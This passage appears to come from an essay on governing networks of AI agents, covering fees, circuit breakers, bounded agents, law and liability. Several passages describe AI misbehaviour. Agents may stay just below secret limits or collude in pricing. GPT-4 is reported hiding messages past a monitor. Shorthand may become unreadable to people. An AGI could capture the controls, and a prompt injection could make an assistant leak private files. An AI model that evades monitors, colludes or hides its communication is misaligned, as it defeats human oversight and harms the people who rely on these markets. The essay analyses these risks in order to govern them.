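
Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents more to add redundant data to a database. A program would compare the meaning of each new entry with that of verified entries already there, and the fee would rise with the similarity. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge that makes people pay for the harm they cause others.

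They give no formula, but a simple version would multiply the redundant share of an entry by the harm a complete duplicate would do. Suppose a complete duplicate costs the other users one cent in total. The agent gains 0.20 cents from storing an entry and spends 0.10 cents writing it.

| | 95% redundant | 5% redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's gain before the fee | 0.10 cents | 0.10 cents |
| Fee | 0.95 cents | 0.05 cents |
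| Agent's gain after the fee | −0.85 cents | 0.05 cents |

Because of the fee, the agent stores only the new information instead of both entries, and nobody has to inspect its motives or forbid anything.

Similarity does not measure usefulness. If a company corrects one revenue figure, the corrected entry is almost identical to the wrong one and would attract a high fee. An invented news story may resemble nothing in the database, so the program also has to check whether new information is true. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that duplicates are sometimes useful, for example as backups, and that each kind of problem would need its own estimate of what information is worth.

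The fee is still one of their more practical ideas, because a database usually has an operator who can charge for access without the agreement of the whole network.

### A tiered circuit breaker

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too sharply. Tomašev and colleagues want similar automatic controls on agents that would tighten as the danger increases. Possible warning signs include a sudden rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools much faster than before.

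Suppose the document-reading agents in a market normally receive 1,000 requests a minute. The operator might set these limits:

| Warning sign | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 3,000 requests a minute | Raise the price of each request from the busiest customers |
| 10,000 requests a minute | Limit how many requests those customers can send |
| Similar surges in several parts of the market | Pause all non-essential activity |

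Each response also alerts the overseers. After a full pause, they work out what happened and contain the problem if necessary before activity resumes.

The tiers make false alarms less disruptive. Requests might triple just because many companies have published their annual results on the same morning. Higher prices would then delay some work, while a full pause would stop everyone's work. However, a breaker that starts with a mild response may give a fast-moving failure time to spread.

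Agents could learn to stay just below a known limit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want some of the limits to change and remain secret, much as auditors do not announce everything they will check. Such limits would not help against harm that builds up slowly without any surge in activity.

A larger problem is that an open network has no single control that shuts it down. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that a halt would have to work across marketplaces, directories and identity services run by different organisations. No standards body has brought these operators together. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped other companies' business because of a suspected emergency.

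### Whether a network would be easier to govern

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI. The reasoning inside a large model is hard to interpret, but people can record, restrict or block the messages and payments that agents exchange. Regulators could set rules for these exchanges without fully understanding any of the models. Ngo similarly suggested that a collective's shared language might make the collective easier to understand.

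This is plausible for a market that somebody designs and runs. But Tomašev and colleagues worry most about a network that nobody planned. Such a network has no operator to keep the records or enforce the rules, whereas a single AGI at least has an owner who can record everything it does and switch it off.

Reid and colleagues make this difference clear, though not in reply to the claim, by distinguishing agents that belong to one organisation, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet in the open. A platform operator can map who deals with whom in the first two settings, but no platform sits between agents in the open, so nobody sees the whole map. Identities are uncertain too. On Moltbook, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

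Even complete records may not reveal what agents are doing. Hammond and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary-looking text and got them past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Reid and colleagues add that agents might drift into a shorthand that people cannot read because it is more efficient. In simulations by Calvano's group, pricing programs colluded without exchanging any messages that could be recorded.

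Tomašev and colleagues admit several difficulties. A market of agents is valuable because it affects the outside world, but every connection that lets useful work out can also let harm out. They propose checking what passes through each connection and having people approve consequential actions, but agents could produce far more of these actions than people can check. If a market generated a million a day and each took two minutes to review, it would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers. AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but nobody yet knows how well weaker systems can supervise stronger ones.

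Safety checks also take computing power and time, so careless agents could drive out careful ones, as bad cars drive out good ones in Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) warns that certification could itself put compliant agents at a disadvantage. It also points out that checking every agent separately does not show that the whole system is safe.

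*Institutional AI* (2026) builds on the four-layer proposal with a "governance graph", a public record of rules, violations and penalties. A monitoring program checks each agent's behaviour against the rules and changes the agent's status if it breaks one. Because the rules concern only observable behaviour, they can apply to very different agents, but they cannot catch hidden collusion. The design places this layer in the program around each agent's model, so in an open network it depends on owners agreeing to install it.

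Central enforcement creates another risk, because whoever controls the directory, the identity records and the circuit breakers has great power over the market. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a powerful company, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take over these systems and disable the protections or use them against others.

### Building with deliberately limited agents

A network could also be safer if developers deliberately limited its agents. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, an Oxford-led position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues that developers should treat such limits as a safety feature. Each agent would have a narrow job, restricted tools and data, and clear rules for what it may receive and return. Many such agents could still do difficult work together.

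If an AI office assistant can read private files, browse unfamiliar websites and send emails, instructions on a malicious website could make it email the files to a stranger. Hyland and colleagues would divide these permissions between agents. One agent could read the web but not the files, and another could read the files but not send anything outside the company. A check between them might then stop the leak.

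A narrow agent is also easier to test, because it should be able to do fewer things. When something goes wrong, investigators can look at the messages between agents to find the faulty part and replace it without retraining the rest.

Hyland and colleagues accept that these systems have weaknesses of their own. Some research and planning needs broad knowledge, and the same skills can serve good and bad purposes. A group's behavior may be hard to predict from that of its members. The most serious objection is that the orchestrator could itself become a single powerful AI if it needs access to everything. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties, having several check one another, and sending important decisions to people.

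Hyland and colleagues argue from examples such as companies and living organisms, and have not tested a complete system of this kind. The experiment with Claude and Llama shows why limiting the individual agents is not enough. Each model lacked something the harmful task required, and the other supplied it. The connections between agents therefore need limits too, which are easier to impose inside one company than on an open network. Hyland and colleagues also expect these systems to achieve less general ability for the same computing power, so competing companies may be tempted to remove the limits.

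Hyland and colleagues propose combining limited agents into a very capable system, but Tomašev and colleagues fear that such agents could unexpectedly add up to a general intelligence, or "patchwork AGI". The two positions are compatible only if people design and keep control of the connections between the agents.

### What current laws cover

Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also applies to large frontier developers.

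Suppose twenty companies each run an agent on a small model, and together the agents can do something dangerous. If none of the models reaches the threshold, neither state law requires anyone to assess the group. If some of the agents run on a frontier model, its developer has duties concerning that model, such as reporting serious incidents, but these do not extend to assessing the whole network.

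The EU AI Act covers more, because it regulates both models and the systems built with them. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must assess and reduce the risks of releasing them. But the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, a choice that *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises. A network of ordinary models could be dangerous even if no model in it is capable enough to be classed as a systemic risk.

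The Act's other main set of rules depends on how a system is used. Systems for purposes such as selecting job applicants count as high-risk, and the rules for them cover risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), most agents are AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. It adds that the Act rests on an unstated assumption that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that each company's role is known.

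A group of agents can still fall under these rules. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) reports that draft guidance from the European Commission treats several AI systems linked in one high-risk use as a single high-risk system. So if an employer's agent sends job applications to a second agent for ranking, both could come under the same rules.

This is harder to apply when agents choose their partners as they work. The employer's agent might find a background-checking agent that did not exist when anyone assessed the original system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify how to define the scope of a risk assessment in such a case. EU law therefore leaves a smaller gap than the two state laws do, but that gap is largest for the networks that most resemble an internet of agents.

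The focus on large models could even encourage companies to build networks. Hyland and colleagues count lighter duties under the EU AI Act as an advantage of using several specialised agents instead of one general model. This incentive would be good if the resulting systems were safer, but a company could also use it as a loophole, dividing a dangerous system into parts mainly to avoid the rules.

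### Who pays for the harm

Liability law can apply after an accident even if no safety regulation did. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised rules on product liability can treat software as a product, so an injured person may not have to prove that the software's maker was careless. Under joint and several liability, a court may be able to make any one of several responsible parties pay the full amount and leave them to divide the cost. Hammond and colleagues think this principle could help with groups of agents.

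It helps only once a court has found someone responsible. In the driving experiment, each model followed a convention that was correct somewhere, so it is unclear which one was defective. Owners of pricing programs may truthfully say that they never agreed to fix prices. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found no liability framework for harm that emerges from coordination when no single agent's action is harmful.

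Tracing the agents may not establish accountability either. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, warn that in long chains of agents "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". They attribute this partly to a division between experts. People who work on AI governance concentrate on models, while people who work on internet governance concentrate on infrastructure and standards, so neither group focuses on rules about who may delegate what to whom.

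Tomašev and colleagues suggest creating a legal form for groups of agents similar to that of a company, which a court can hold liable as a whole without deciding which employee caused the harm. This could suit a stable group with a common plan, which List might call a group agent, but it suits a market less well. A company has a registered name, directors and assets from which it can pay damages, while agents that worked together for ten minutes may have none of these.

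A marketplace could fill part of this gap by requiring every agent to have a verified owner and insurance, as Tomašev and colleagues propose. An injured client could then claim from the insurer without first proving which agent was at fault. Agents that trade outside such marketplaces would remain uninsured, and their owners might be impossible to find.
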